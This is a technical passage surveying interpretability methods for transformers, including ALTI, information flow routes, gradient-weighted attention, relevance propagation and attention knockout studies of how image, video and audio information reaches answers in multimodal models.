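Ferrando and colleagues tested the scores on BERT models trained to judge film reviews or to choose between singular and plural verbs. They removed up to half of the tokens, starting with those each method ranked highest, and averaged the resulting fall in the probability of the model's answer. A larger fall means a better ranking. The last row shows integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one.

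| Numbers used in each layer | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDB) | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores, with half for the residual stream (rollout) | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Lengths of the vectors | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| Closeness to the total, with squared differences | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| Closeness to the total, with absolute differences (ALTI) | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |
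| None (integrated gradients) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |

Moving from attention scores to vector lengths helped on every task, and most on verbs. That step also replaces the assumption that the residual stream contributes half with its measured size, so value vectors may not account for all of the improvement. On the reviews, accounting for direction helped more than accounting for length. Absolute differences added little in BERT.

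ALTI also did best on a fourth dataset, Yelp reviews. The paper gives two different figures for BERT there (0.255 and 0.221), but both are about twice the next best method's 0.118. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

All of these models are encoders without a causal mask, so the results don't show how far a chain of contributions would drift towards the first token in a decoder. The drift may be smaller than in rollout, because the first token's ALTI contribution, unlike its attention score, can be exactly zero. ALTI also measures the residual stream's share, the change that helped most in Herasimchyk and colleagues' comparison.

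ALTI leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the classifier that turns the final vector into an answer, so it gives the same scores whether the question is why a review looked positive or why it didn't look negative. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the whole encoder layer with Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. A token like B, which pushes against the total, would therefore count.

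### Keeping only the strong connections

A graph of all contributions in a large model is too big to inspect. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extract the part that matters for one prediction by working backwards from it:

1. Start with the final vector at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every connection that leads into it.
3. Keep the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold τ, and add the vectors they come from.
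4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each added vector, down to the input.

Importance is the ALTI contribution, except that each head's contribution from each token counts as a separate vector and the feed-forward block has its own connection.

In an invented example, a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks reads "the cat slept". In the last layer, the importances for position 3 ("slept") are 0.68 from itself, 0.30 from position 2 ("cat") and 0.02 from position 1 ("the"). In the layer below, they are 0.90 from itself, 0.07 from "cat" and 0.03 from "the", while those for position 2 are 0.75 from itself and 0.25 from "the". With τ = 0.04, the method drops both direct connections from "the" to position 3. But "the" stays in the graph through "cat", because the connections from "the" to "cat" in the lower layer (0.25) and from "cat" to position 3 in the last layer (0.30) are both above the threshold.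 With τ = 0.35, only position 3's connections to itself remain.

The threshold applies to one connection at a time, so a long route can pass when a stronger direct connection fails. Three connections of 0.05 in a row all pass τ = 0.04, although their product is 0.000125, while a direct connection of 0.03 fails. Also, if 500 tokens each contribute 0.001, they supply half of the vector, but none appears in the graph. Because the importances at each point add up to 1, fewer than 100 connections can pass τ = 0.01 and fewer than 25 can pass τ = 0.04, however long the prompt is.

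The threshold also favours feed-forward blocks, because each block enters the comparison as a single vector while the attention step is split into one vector per head and token. Ferrando and Voita point this out and suggest separate thresholds, but didn't try them.

### What the routes contain

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by activation patching. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With τ = 0.03, the routes consisted largely of attention heads in the known circuit, but they also contained several other heads, which appeared for nearly every prompt. These extra heads were about as active in prompts with three different names. Patching compares two prompts, so it can miss a head that plays the same role in both. Patching had found heads that copy from the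 previous token, but these also mattered for both kinds of prompt, so they aren't specific to this task.

Another task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The original patching study used a start year ending in 01 as its contrast. The routes hardly changed with that contrast, which makes sense because the model still has to choose a number above 01. With a start year ending in 00, the heads known for this task became less important. This supports the earlier point that the choice of corrupted prompt limits what patching can find.

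Overlap with a known circuit is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the connections the method drops are unnecessary. Testing that would require blocking those connections and running the model again. Both tasks are also short and artificial.

Ferrando and Voita measured the importance of each connection in Llama 2 7B over 1,000 ordinary sentences. They called a head a previous-token head if it drew more than half of its contribution from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Other important heads in the lower layers joined the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. Some heads mattered little on ordinary text but were very important for addition, code or non-English languages.

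For later tokens, the first full stop in a text acted much like a beginning-of-sequence token. Except in the first and last few layers, attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing to its vector. This happened even when the full stop didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Because so little is added to its vector, the full stop looks like a sink and not an anchor token, a difference that an attention map doesn't show.

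The method has since become part of the LLM Transparency Tool, an open-source program from Meta's researchers.

### Two very different cut-offs

Token propagation probability also depends on a cut-off, but it cuts something else.

| | Information flow routes | Token propagation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity compared with the limit | A vector's contribution to a sum | A token's logit minus the mean logit |
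| Limits | One, chosen by the researcher | Two, fixed by the clipped formula |
| Uses value vectors | Yes | No |
| Result for one prompt | A graph of retained connections | "Active" or "inactive" for each token |
| Result over many inputs | How often a head is in the graph | The probability itself |

In the earlier draw with logits 7, 1, 1, 1 and −5, the first token received 99.3% of the attention but counted as inactive because it lay above the upper limit. An information flow route would keep its connection unless its value vector were very short or pointed away from the total. The three middle tokens each received 0.25% of the attention but counted as active. If all the value vectors were about equally long, a route with τ = 0.01 would drop these three.

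The two cut-offs also give different results for a sink. In a long prompt, a sink with 95% of the attention and a value vector near zero counts as active under one cut-off, but contributes too little to enter a route under the other. Low importance means that little content arrived on this prompt. This can't be inferred from a low propagation probability alone, which means that a position's logit often falls outside a certain range.

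### Multiplying scores by gradients

Contributions describe what enters a vector, not whether the rest of the model uses it. A gradient covers the rest of the model. Many recent papers compute, for each layer,

$$I_{ij}=\sum_h\left|\,\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{ij}}\right|$$

where the loss ℒ is usually minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. Some papers average over heads instead of adding them up, which doesn't change the ranking. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the attention score fell to zero, assuming that the loss keeps changing at its current rate.

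The head in the knockout example has attention scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and value vectors of 5, 6 and 3, so its output is 5. If the loss falls by 0.1 for each unit of output, the gradients with respect to the scores are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.3. Multiplying each score by its gradient gives products of size 0.35, 0.12 and 0.03. Setting the first score to zero after softmax would cut the output to 1.5 and raise the loss by 0.35, the size of the first product. But masking the first token before softmax, as in the knockout that Geva and colleagues used, would leave the output and the loss unchanged. The measure therefore estimates the effect of zeroing a score after softmax, not the effect of the knockout.

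The estimate can be far off with a less convenient loss. In the example with two mentions of Lima, slightly weakening the connection to either mention hardly changes the answer, so both connections get values near zero.

The measure also doesn't trace a connection's content back to the words it came from. The gradient covers only the path from that content to the output. A high value for "Music" in layer 30 shows that the answer depends on the vector at that position, which by then holds information from other tokens and from feed-forward blocks.

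*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) used the measure to study prompts that contain worked examples, such as film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". In the shallow layers, the values were high for connections from the review text to these label words. In the deep layers, they were highest for connections from the label words to the final position. The paper's hypothesis is that label words gather content from the examples and later supply it to the answer. The results fit this hypothesis but don't prove that the content a label word passes on is what it received from the examples.

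### Reading saliency maps of reasoning

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to questions about cause and effect. They marked the evidence for the right answer in 500 passages and averaged the values between pairs of text segments in Qwen3-4B. The table shows the values leading to the option the model chose.

| Type of question | Model's answer | From the evidence | From the rest of the passage | Ratio |
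|---|---|---|---|---|
| What caused this? | Right | 0.169 | 0.095 | 1.8 |
| | Wrong | 0.125 | 0.126 | 1.0 |
| What would an action do? | Right | 0.114 | 0.086 | 1.3 |
| | Wrong | 0.094 | 0.086 | 1.1 |
| What if things had been different? | Right | 0.110 | 0.081 | 1.4 |
| | Wrong | 0.099 | 0.088 | 1.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts interfere when the model has to identify causes, and that it hardly uses the passage for the harder questions. The ratios suggest a smaller difference, since correct answers are associated with more flow from the evidence in all three cases. Individual values are hard to compare between columns of their results because the five segment averages always add up to 1, so an increase in one lowers at least one other.

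Overlapping words could also explain the first two rows. The right option for a question about causes repeats the cause or effect described in the passage, while one type of wrong option repeats an irrelevant fact from it. A connection between matching words could produce this pattern whatever role the evidence plays in the choice. Adding the evidence to the prompt as a separate part raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points, so the model benefits from having the evidence picked out, but this result doesn't test the saliency values.

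Xu and colleagues pool the values over whole steps of a model's reasoning, taking absolute values first so that positive and negative values within a step don't cancel. In wrong solutions, the shallow layers concentrated on the step the model was writing, and the final summary drew less on earlier steps. An intervention designed to counteract both patterns raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems from 54.9% to 66.7%. But the intervention in the shallow layers adjusts plain attention scores while the model is writing, because computing gradients at every step would be too slow. The improvement is therefore at best indirect evidence for the gradients, and Xu and colleagues call the causal link suggestive.

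Some methods chain these values through the layers to reach the input. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, does this for models that answer questions about pictures. The method keeps only products that favour the generated token, combines the heads into one matrix *E* per layer, and scales each row of *E* to add up to 1. It then updates a running matrix *R*, which starts as the identity:

$$R\leftarrow R+(I+\alpha_\ell E_\ell)\,R$$

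The weights α<sub>ℓ</sub> depend on the size of each layer's gradients and on its depth, and they add up to 1 over all layers. Once the rows of *R* are rescaled to add up to 1, every position therefore keeps at least 61% of its weight on its own token, however many layers the model has. This minimum prevents the collapse onto the first token that occurs in rollout, but it follows from how the formula is constructed, not from a measurement of how much of a vector comes from the residual stream.

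### Passing the output back in shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. In a linear layer with inputs *x<sub>i</sub>* and weights *w<sub>ij</sub>*, an input's relevance is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\,w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a value's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a value of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, the inputs receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. The guiding principle is conservation, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes as the requirement that the relevances in every layer add up to the output score. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the method to transformers to find out which attention heads matter.

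Relevance shares can be very large even though conservation fixes their sum. If a value of 0.1 is the sum of 3 and −2.9, its inputs receive 30 times and −29 times its relevance. Implementations limit this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which introduces a small error in the total.

In a purely linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives that input's share of the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows why this fails in attention. A token's vector supplies content to a head's output and also helps determine the attention scores through softmax. The gradient includes both effects, so the products no longer add up to the output.

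A head with two tokens illustrates this. Suppose the tokens have one-number vectors, 1 and −1, and the query is 1. If the logits are the products of the vectors with the query, they are also 1 and −1. Softmax gives scores of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76.

| | Token with vector 1 | Token with vector −1 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
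| The same, with attention scores held fixed | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |

The ordinary products add up to more than twice the output. They also give the second token a positive value, although its content lowers the output. In this head, the excess of 0.84 is twice the covariance between the logits and the token vectors, weighted by the attention scores. The excess disappears only when the two are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the logits are computed from those vectors.

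Layer normalization causes the opposite problem. Doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of inputs and gradients sum to almost zero. With a variance of 1 and the usual constant of 0.00001 in the denominator, only 0.001% of the relevance remains.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention scores and the normalization factor as constants when they compute gradients. This restores conservation, as the second row of the table shows. However, the query gets no relevance, so the explanation covers what a head copies but not why it attended where it did. In an induction head, the word before the copied word would get no credit for making the head attend there. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* adds that this early version had no special rule for the feed-forward blocks.

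AttnLRP, a 2024 method, is designed to recover the missing part. When a head multiplies attention scores by value vectors, AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each, then passes the scores' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

### When the order of multiplication matters

Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors can give different attributions for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the function *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, which outputs 24 for inputs of 2, 3 and 4. If the network multiplies *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> first, *x*<sub>3</sub> receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each, but if it multiplies *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> first, *x*<sub>1</sub> receives the 12.

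| | *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2 | *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3 | *x*<sub>3</sub> = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for (*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)*x*<sub>3</sub> | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance for *x*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Effect of setting the input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both networks compute the same function and have the same gradients, so the difference between their relevances can't reflect how the output depends on the inputs. Both sets of relevances satisfy conservation, so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. The leave-one-out effects don't depend on the order, but they add up to 72. For a product like this, no explanation can both conserve the output and match the leave-one-out effects.

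You et al. then trained two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, which allows the two multiplications in attention to be done in either order. The classifiers had the same weights and computed the same function, but their AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The example shows that the halving rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error is in a language model.

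They also tested BERT on film reviews. In the table, CP-LRP is the rule that holds attention scores fixed. The deletion gap compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
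| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Both versions of relevance propagation did much better than rollout. On the short SST reviews, leaving out softmax more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. On the long IMDB reviews, it made almost no difference. You et al. suggest two likely sources of error in the softmax rule. When the logits are equal, the rule spreads relevance equally across the tokens, even if none of them matters. Its linear approximation can also miss the large effect of removing a token.

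The leave-one-out ranking itself has a much smaller deletion gap on IMDB than relevance propagation. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so removing one word at a time can hide each word's importance, as with the two mentions of Lima. A low correlation with leave-one-out on such texts is therefore not necessarily a fault.

Integrated gradients did worse than rollout here but much better in Ferrando and colleagues' tests, which also used BERT on film reviews. The method's results depend on the blank input and on how one combines the entries of each token's vector, so a comparison with "the gradient method" means little without these details.

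### What each method costs

A forward pass runs the model from input to output. A backward pass computes gradients in the other direction and takes roughly twice as long.

| Method | Passes to explain one generated token | Main additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1 forward | Multiplying attention matrices |
| ALTI | 1 forward | One vector for every pair of positions in every layer |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward | One vector per head and source token, only where the route leads |
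| Scores times gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | Storing the gradients of all attention scores |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | Changing the gradient rules inside the model |
| Leave-one-out | 1 forward, plus 1 for each input token | None |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, leave-one-out takes 1,001 forward passes, while the gradient methods take about as long as three forward passes. Integrated gradients falls in between with the 100 steps per explanation that Ferrando and colleagues used. Relevance propagation needs no more passes than an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. Ali and colleagues' version can be faster than the ordinary gradient because it skips part of the calculation.

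Computing contributions doesn't require a backward pass, but it takes more arithmetic within each layer. In a decoder whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs of positions, so the contribution vectors contain about 2 billion numbers per layer. The gradients of every attention score in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads contain about 1 billion numbers for the whole model. Both figures grow with the square of the prompt's length.

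Information flow routes save work by computing importances only for vectors already in the graph. Ferrando and Voita report 5 seconds for 50 prompts in GPT-2 Small, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. The 8-minute figure comes from another paper, so hardware could explain part of the difference.

A gradient starts from one output, so explaining each token of a 300-token answer takes 300 backward passes, as in Shen's method. ALTI gets the contributions to all positions from one forward pass, but the contributions to a position are the same for "Apple" as for any other token the model could have produced there.

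## What do attention scores show and hide in multimodal models?

LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens usually far outnumber the text tokens, yet they receive little attention in most layers. *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) measured what share of the answer's attention goes to the system prompt, the image and the user's question in each of the model's 32 layers. The image's share falls quickly in the first few layers, is below 2% after the third, and rises again only in the last. The system prompt gets the most attention, as it did in Tang and colleagues' maps.

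When attention to the picture is low, the model may be making little use of it and answering mostly from the text and patterns learned in training. Or earlier layers may have already moved the picture's content into text positions, where later layers read it. The attention map looks the same in both cases. Averaging over heads can also hide a single head that attends strongly to the picture.

### Blocking the routes from picture to answer

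In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention knockout to find out which route the content takes. They took about 5,500 questions of six types from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs (for example, "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"). They kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Their main model was LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and they blocked attention in windows of 9 layers.

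| Blocked connection | Where the answer's probability fell | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| From picture to question | First few layers | About 60% on average |
| From picture to question | Around layer 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| From question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% |
| From picture to last position | Hardly anywhere | Negligible for most question types |

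The last position seems to get the picture's content mainly from the question, which supports the second reading of the low attention scores. An answer can depend heavily on the picture even when the last position attends little to it.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then divided the picture's patches into those that contain the objects in the question and the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question positions first receive general information about the picture and then details of the relevant objects. But the two groups can differ greatly in size, and blocking many patches disturbs a head more than blocking a few, so blocking equal numbers from each group would be a fairer comparison.

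They also applied the model's output matrix to the last position's vector after every layer. Around the middle of the model, the probability of the correct word in lower case rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%. In later layers, the capitalized form replaced it. The model had therefore often computed the answer by the halfway point, and some of the later computation changed its capitalization.

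Information takes a similar route in newer models. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B a picture and a text that supported different answers, and an instruction to use one of them. Blocking attention from the picture to the instruction strongly reduced the models' preference for the specified source, while blocking it from the picture to the generated answer barely changed that preference.

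Blocking the words in the instruction that named the source to use had a large effect, while blocking those that set the answer's format, such as "Answer the question with a single word", had little. This suggests that the instruction's closeness to the answer doesn't alone explain its importance. In over 95% of cases, the instruction's vectors in the deeper layers also favoured the answer the model later gave. That figure comes from examples where the model followed the instruction, so it doesn't show how often these vectors would reveal a coming mistake.

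### Evidence for a direct route

Naming the main object in a picture seems to work differently. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked models "What is the main object in the image?" and studied 200 correct answers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the picture's content went directly to the final position and to pieces of the word "ASSISTANT" just before it, and almost none went to the words of the question. Keeping the picture available only to the final position and the "ASSISTANT" pieces preserved 97.7% of the measured output.

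The task may explain part of the conflict with Zhang, Yadav and colleagues. A question about a door and a bed has words that the model can match with parts of the picture, while "main object" names no particular object. The experiments also differ in how they block attention. Blocking it in a 9-layer window still lets the last position attend to the picture in the other layers, so this method can underestimate a direct route that the model uses repeatedly.

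The studies also differ in what replaces the blocked content. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues masked the picture before softmax, which also increases the weight on other tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced the picture's keys and values with average ones, so a head still received something typical of a picture. They found that early heads in the LLaVA models gave the picture a lot of attention but contributed little. Some of the 60% drop in the first layers could therefore come from removing what all pictures have in common rather than details of the particular picture. Repeating the GQA experiment with average keys and values would separate these effects.

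Kim and colleagues also tested whether attention scores identify the important heads. Removing one head at a time worked badly, since in 80% of cases no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect. They therefore removed many combinations of heads and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat\pi(x)=\sum_h \theta_h x_h+b$$

Here *x<sub>h</sub>* is 1 if head *h* can read the picture and 0 if it can't, and θ<sub>h</sub> is that head's estimated contribution to the answer's logit. The predicted logits had a correlation above 0.88 with the measured ones in all ten models. The estimated contributions did not correlate significantly with how much attention the heads gave the picture.

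Attention scores were a better guide to which parts of the image mattered. In an experiment that removed combinations of image tokens instead of heads, each token's contribution had a correlation of 0.70 with its attention score in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many tokens with high scores still contributed little, and some background tokens contributed a lot, possibly because the visual encoder mixes information across tokens.

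A bright patch on an attention map is some evidence that the patch matters, but we can learn little about a head from its total attention to the picture. Both results come from tasks where the model names one main object, and they may not hold for questions about relations or for long captions.

### A spike of attention to video

A model's attention to a picture can be low when its answer depends on the picture and high when it doesn't. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes video with sound. As the model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question, its attention to video and audio fell through most of the layers. Attention to video then jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer.

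If the model were taking information from the video again before answering, blocking the video in these layers should reduce accuracy. The test used AV-SpeakerBench, a set of questions about who says what in a video.

| Blocked in layers 31–35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.24% |
| Video, for the last position | 42.24% |
| Video, for all text positions | 42.31% |
| Video and audio, for all text positions | 42.52% |

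Accuracy rose by at most 0.28 percentage points. The mask covers every text position, so the result can't be due to video information reaching the answer through the question in the same layers. Individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, and the model answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. But there is no sign that the late attention to video helps the model.

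The spike falls on a few tokens, generally the first one of a frame. Their vectors are unusually long and have extreme values in the same three entries as an attention sink in the system prompt. *See What You Are Told* calls such image tokens visual attention sinks. They are easier to misread than a sink at the start of a prompt, because attention to a patch of the picture looks as if the model is using the picture.

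Some methods try to improve a model by moving the attention weight on visual sinks to other image tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.20 to a visual sink, 0.05 to the rest of the picture and 0.75 to text. Masking the sink before softmax raises the rest of the picture to 0.0625 and text to 0.9375. Moving the sink's weight only to the rest of the picture raises that share to 0.25 and leaves text at 0.75, so the other image patches contribute five times as much as before.

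If the sink's value vector is short, as is usual for sinks in text, this change makes the picture's total contribution much larger, although the picture's share of attention stays at 0.25. The change can help if later computations still depend on the picture's content, but there is little reason to expect it to help where blocking the whole picture has no effect. The earlier results for Vissink, a method of this kind, were mixed.

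### What gradients add for pictures

*From Redundancy to Relevance* introduced LLaVA-CAM because attention scores alone don't show what affects the answer. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the answer's output logits with respect to the vectors in one layer.
2. Use the gradients to give each entry of the vectors a weight.
3. Multiply the entries at each image position by these weights, add up the results, and set negative totals to zero.
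4. Repeat this with random noise added to the picture, average the maps, and lay the average over the picture.

For questions about a mushroom or a copepod in ScienceQA, the maps focused on the relevant region in the early layers and spread out in later ones. For questions that required reading text in a picture or checking whether an object was there, they stayed focused through more layers. The study tested these patterns by removing all image tokens from a chosen layer onward in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the study, the cliff layer is the earliest layer from which the tokens can be removed without reducing accuracy.

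| Task | Cliff layer | Result with all image tokens | Result without them from the cliff layer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 12 | 65.00% correct | 66.48% correct |
| Reading text in pictures (TextVQA) | 18 | 59.34% correct | 60.02% correct |
| Checking for objects (POPE) | 22 or 24 | 84.70% correct | 85.51% correct |
| Captions (CHAIR) | About 30 | 13.80% with a hallucination | 13.80% with a hallucination |

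*From Redundancy to Relevance* gives both 22 and 24 for POPE. The slight improvements are weak evidence because the layer used was the one where removal looked harmless on the same task. The difference between tasks is more informative.

Attention scores and LLaVA-CAM give different layers for when the image stops mattering. Attention to the image nearly vanishes after layer 3, but the model still depends on the image tokens up to layer 12 for science questions and about layer 30 for captions. So not all of the image content has moved into the text by the time attention falls below 2%, and the small amount of remaining attention still carries information the model uses.

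Both measures increase again in layer 32. The study suggests that the model may use image information again there before answering, but says this idea is unverified. Its own removal test is evidence against the idea, because accuracy stays about the same when layer 32 has no image tokens.

The bright LLaVA-CAM map for layer 32 also can't show that the image vectors it uses influenced the answer. The method takes these vectors after the attention step. Layer 32 is the last layer, so each image vector then passes only through the feed-forward block at its own position, and no later attention step can carry it to the answer. The true gradient at the image positions must be zero. The map may be bright because the method applies weights computed from other positions. The study chose this point in the layer partly because it gave the clearest heat maps, but a clear map isn't necessarily faithful.

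Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, multiplied attention scores by their gradients to study the same 7-billion-parameter model. They used the results to design HiMAP, a method for discarding image tokens. The system prompt gets the most attention, but the instruction tokens have by far the highest importance when gradients are included. An attention sink in the system prompt would explain this, since changing its score has little effect on the answer.

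Yin and colleagues found that blocking attention from the picture to the instruction in the first five layers greatly changed the model's answers. They also found that the average image token had only 0.03% of the importance of the average instruction token. There are more image tokens, but if the instruction had 60 tokens, the picture's total importance would still be only about 0.3% of the instruction's. These importance figures therefore understate how much the model uses the picture.

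The two findings are compatible because a gradient measures the effect of a small change to one connection. If twenty patches all show the same dog, that effect is close to zero for each patch, as it was for the two mentions of Lima. Yin and colleagues also sum across heads before taking absolute values, so heads with opposite effects can cancel. The 0.03% is better read as a sign that single image tokens are replaceable than as a measure of how much the picture contributes to the answer.

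Their scores also suggest that image content follows different routes at different depths. In layers 1–3, connections from the image to the instruction were more important than those among image tokens. In layers 8–16, connections among image tokens were more important. They checked this in the 13-billion-parameter model by blocking each type of connection and comparing the effects. The logarithm of the ratio of the image-to-image effect to the image-to-instruction effect rose from −0.5 in the shallow layers to about 1.2 in the deeper ones. If the logarithm is natural, blocking connections among image tokens had about 0.6 times the effect of blocking connections to the instruction in the shallow layers, and about 3.3 times the effect in the deeper ones.

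A ratio doesn't show whether either effect is large. Content exchanged between image tokens also can't affect the answer unless a text position later attends to it. If image tokens improve one another's vectors in layers 8–16, that benefit must still reach the text. This could happen in captioning, which depends on the picture until about layer 30. In ScienceQA, removing the picture from layer 12 on does no harm, so the benefit would have to reach the text within the first few of those layers.

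### Attention at the word that needs the picture

Most of these experiments examine a single answer word. In a longer response, only some words depend on the picture. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) follows attention through whole responses by two LLaVA-OneVision models and two Qwen2.5-VL models. In the main task, the model had to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem, using a fixed sentence for each answer.

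They added up the scores for each part of the input, averaged them over all heads and layers, and subtracted each part's usual level. Attention to the picture was moderate or low during "The fruit in the image is", peaked when the model produced the name of the fruit, and dropped for the arithmetic. Reversing the order of the tasks also reversed the order of the peaks.

A peak alone could be a side effect, so they blocked access to the picture at different moments, either only for the position producing the next word or for every position after the picture. Blocking access for every later position also prevents the question and the earlier words of the answer from passing on the picture's content.

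| Blocked positions | Moment | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Current position | Name of the fruit | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| All positions after the picture | Name of the fruit | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| All positions after the picture | Introductory words | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

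The percentages are the share of fruits named correctly. Blocking the picture during the introductory words did not lower accuracy, but blocking it at the name lowered accuracy sharply in every model. The peak in attention therefore marks a moment when the model depends on the picture.

The table is also evidence for a direct route from the image to the current position when the model names objects. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, blocking only the current position from attending to the image cut accuracy by about half, even though the other positions could still attend to it. Blocking those positions as well reduced accuracy further, so the model uses both the direct route and the route through other positions. Gupta and colleagues blocked attention in all layers, which may be why they found a larger direct effect than Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who blocked it in windows of layers.

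Without the picture, the models failed in different ways. LLaVA-OneVision 7B often answered "apple" or "banana", whatever the fruit was. The smallest model used words from the arithmetic problem in answers such as "the fruit in the image is money". Others denied that there was a fruit, and some first denied it and then named the right one. When only the current position was blocked, the smallest model gave more denials and more answers with words from the arithmetic problem than it did under the wider block, which explains why its accuracy was lower.

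High attention was still misleading for some tokens. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the first token of the prompt received about 30% of the attention, but blocking it throughout the response raised accuracy on fruits from 64.9% to 71.1%. Subtracting each token's usual attention score makes such attention sinks nearly disappear from the plot, because their scores hardly change from word to word. This subtraction would also hide a token that contributes steadily, so a flat line isn't evidence that a token has no influence.

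A peak in attention can also appear one step late. Attention to the picture stayed high just after the name of a fruit, when the model processes that name as its latest input. This may be because the word matches the picture, rather than because predicting the next word requires visual information. The evidence on attention to the arithmetic problem is weaker than the evidence on the picture, since the models solved fewer than 4% of the problems. Their whole response was limited to 25 tokens, which leaves no room for working out an answer.

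### Routes that depend on the task

The results on direct and indirect routes may conflict because the route depends on the task. *From Senses to Decisions* tested this within one model by blocking audio and video separately. Information mainly flowed from the recording to the question in the middle layers, then from the question to the last position in the late layers. How much each type of token contributed depended on what the question asked.

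The model relied mainly on video to answer questions about visible actions. For questions about what someone said, it relied on audio, video and exchanges between them. It also relied mainly on video to identify who spoke most quietly, although loudness is a property of sound. Suharitdamrong and colleagues explain that the model has to find the man with the glasses before it can choose him as the answer. Blocking exchanges between different stretches of audio had little effect on any task, probably because the audio encoder had already combined them.

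The arrangement of the input also changed the route. When the prompt contained several pictures and recordings with text between them, content reached the answer along parallel paths instead of one main path. Averaging over mixed prompts could therefore produce a route that occurs in few individual prompts.

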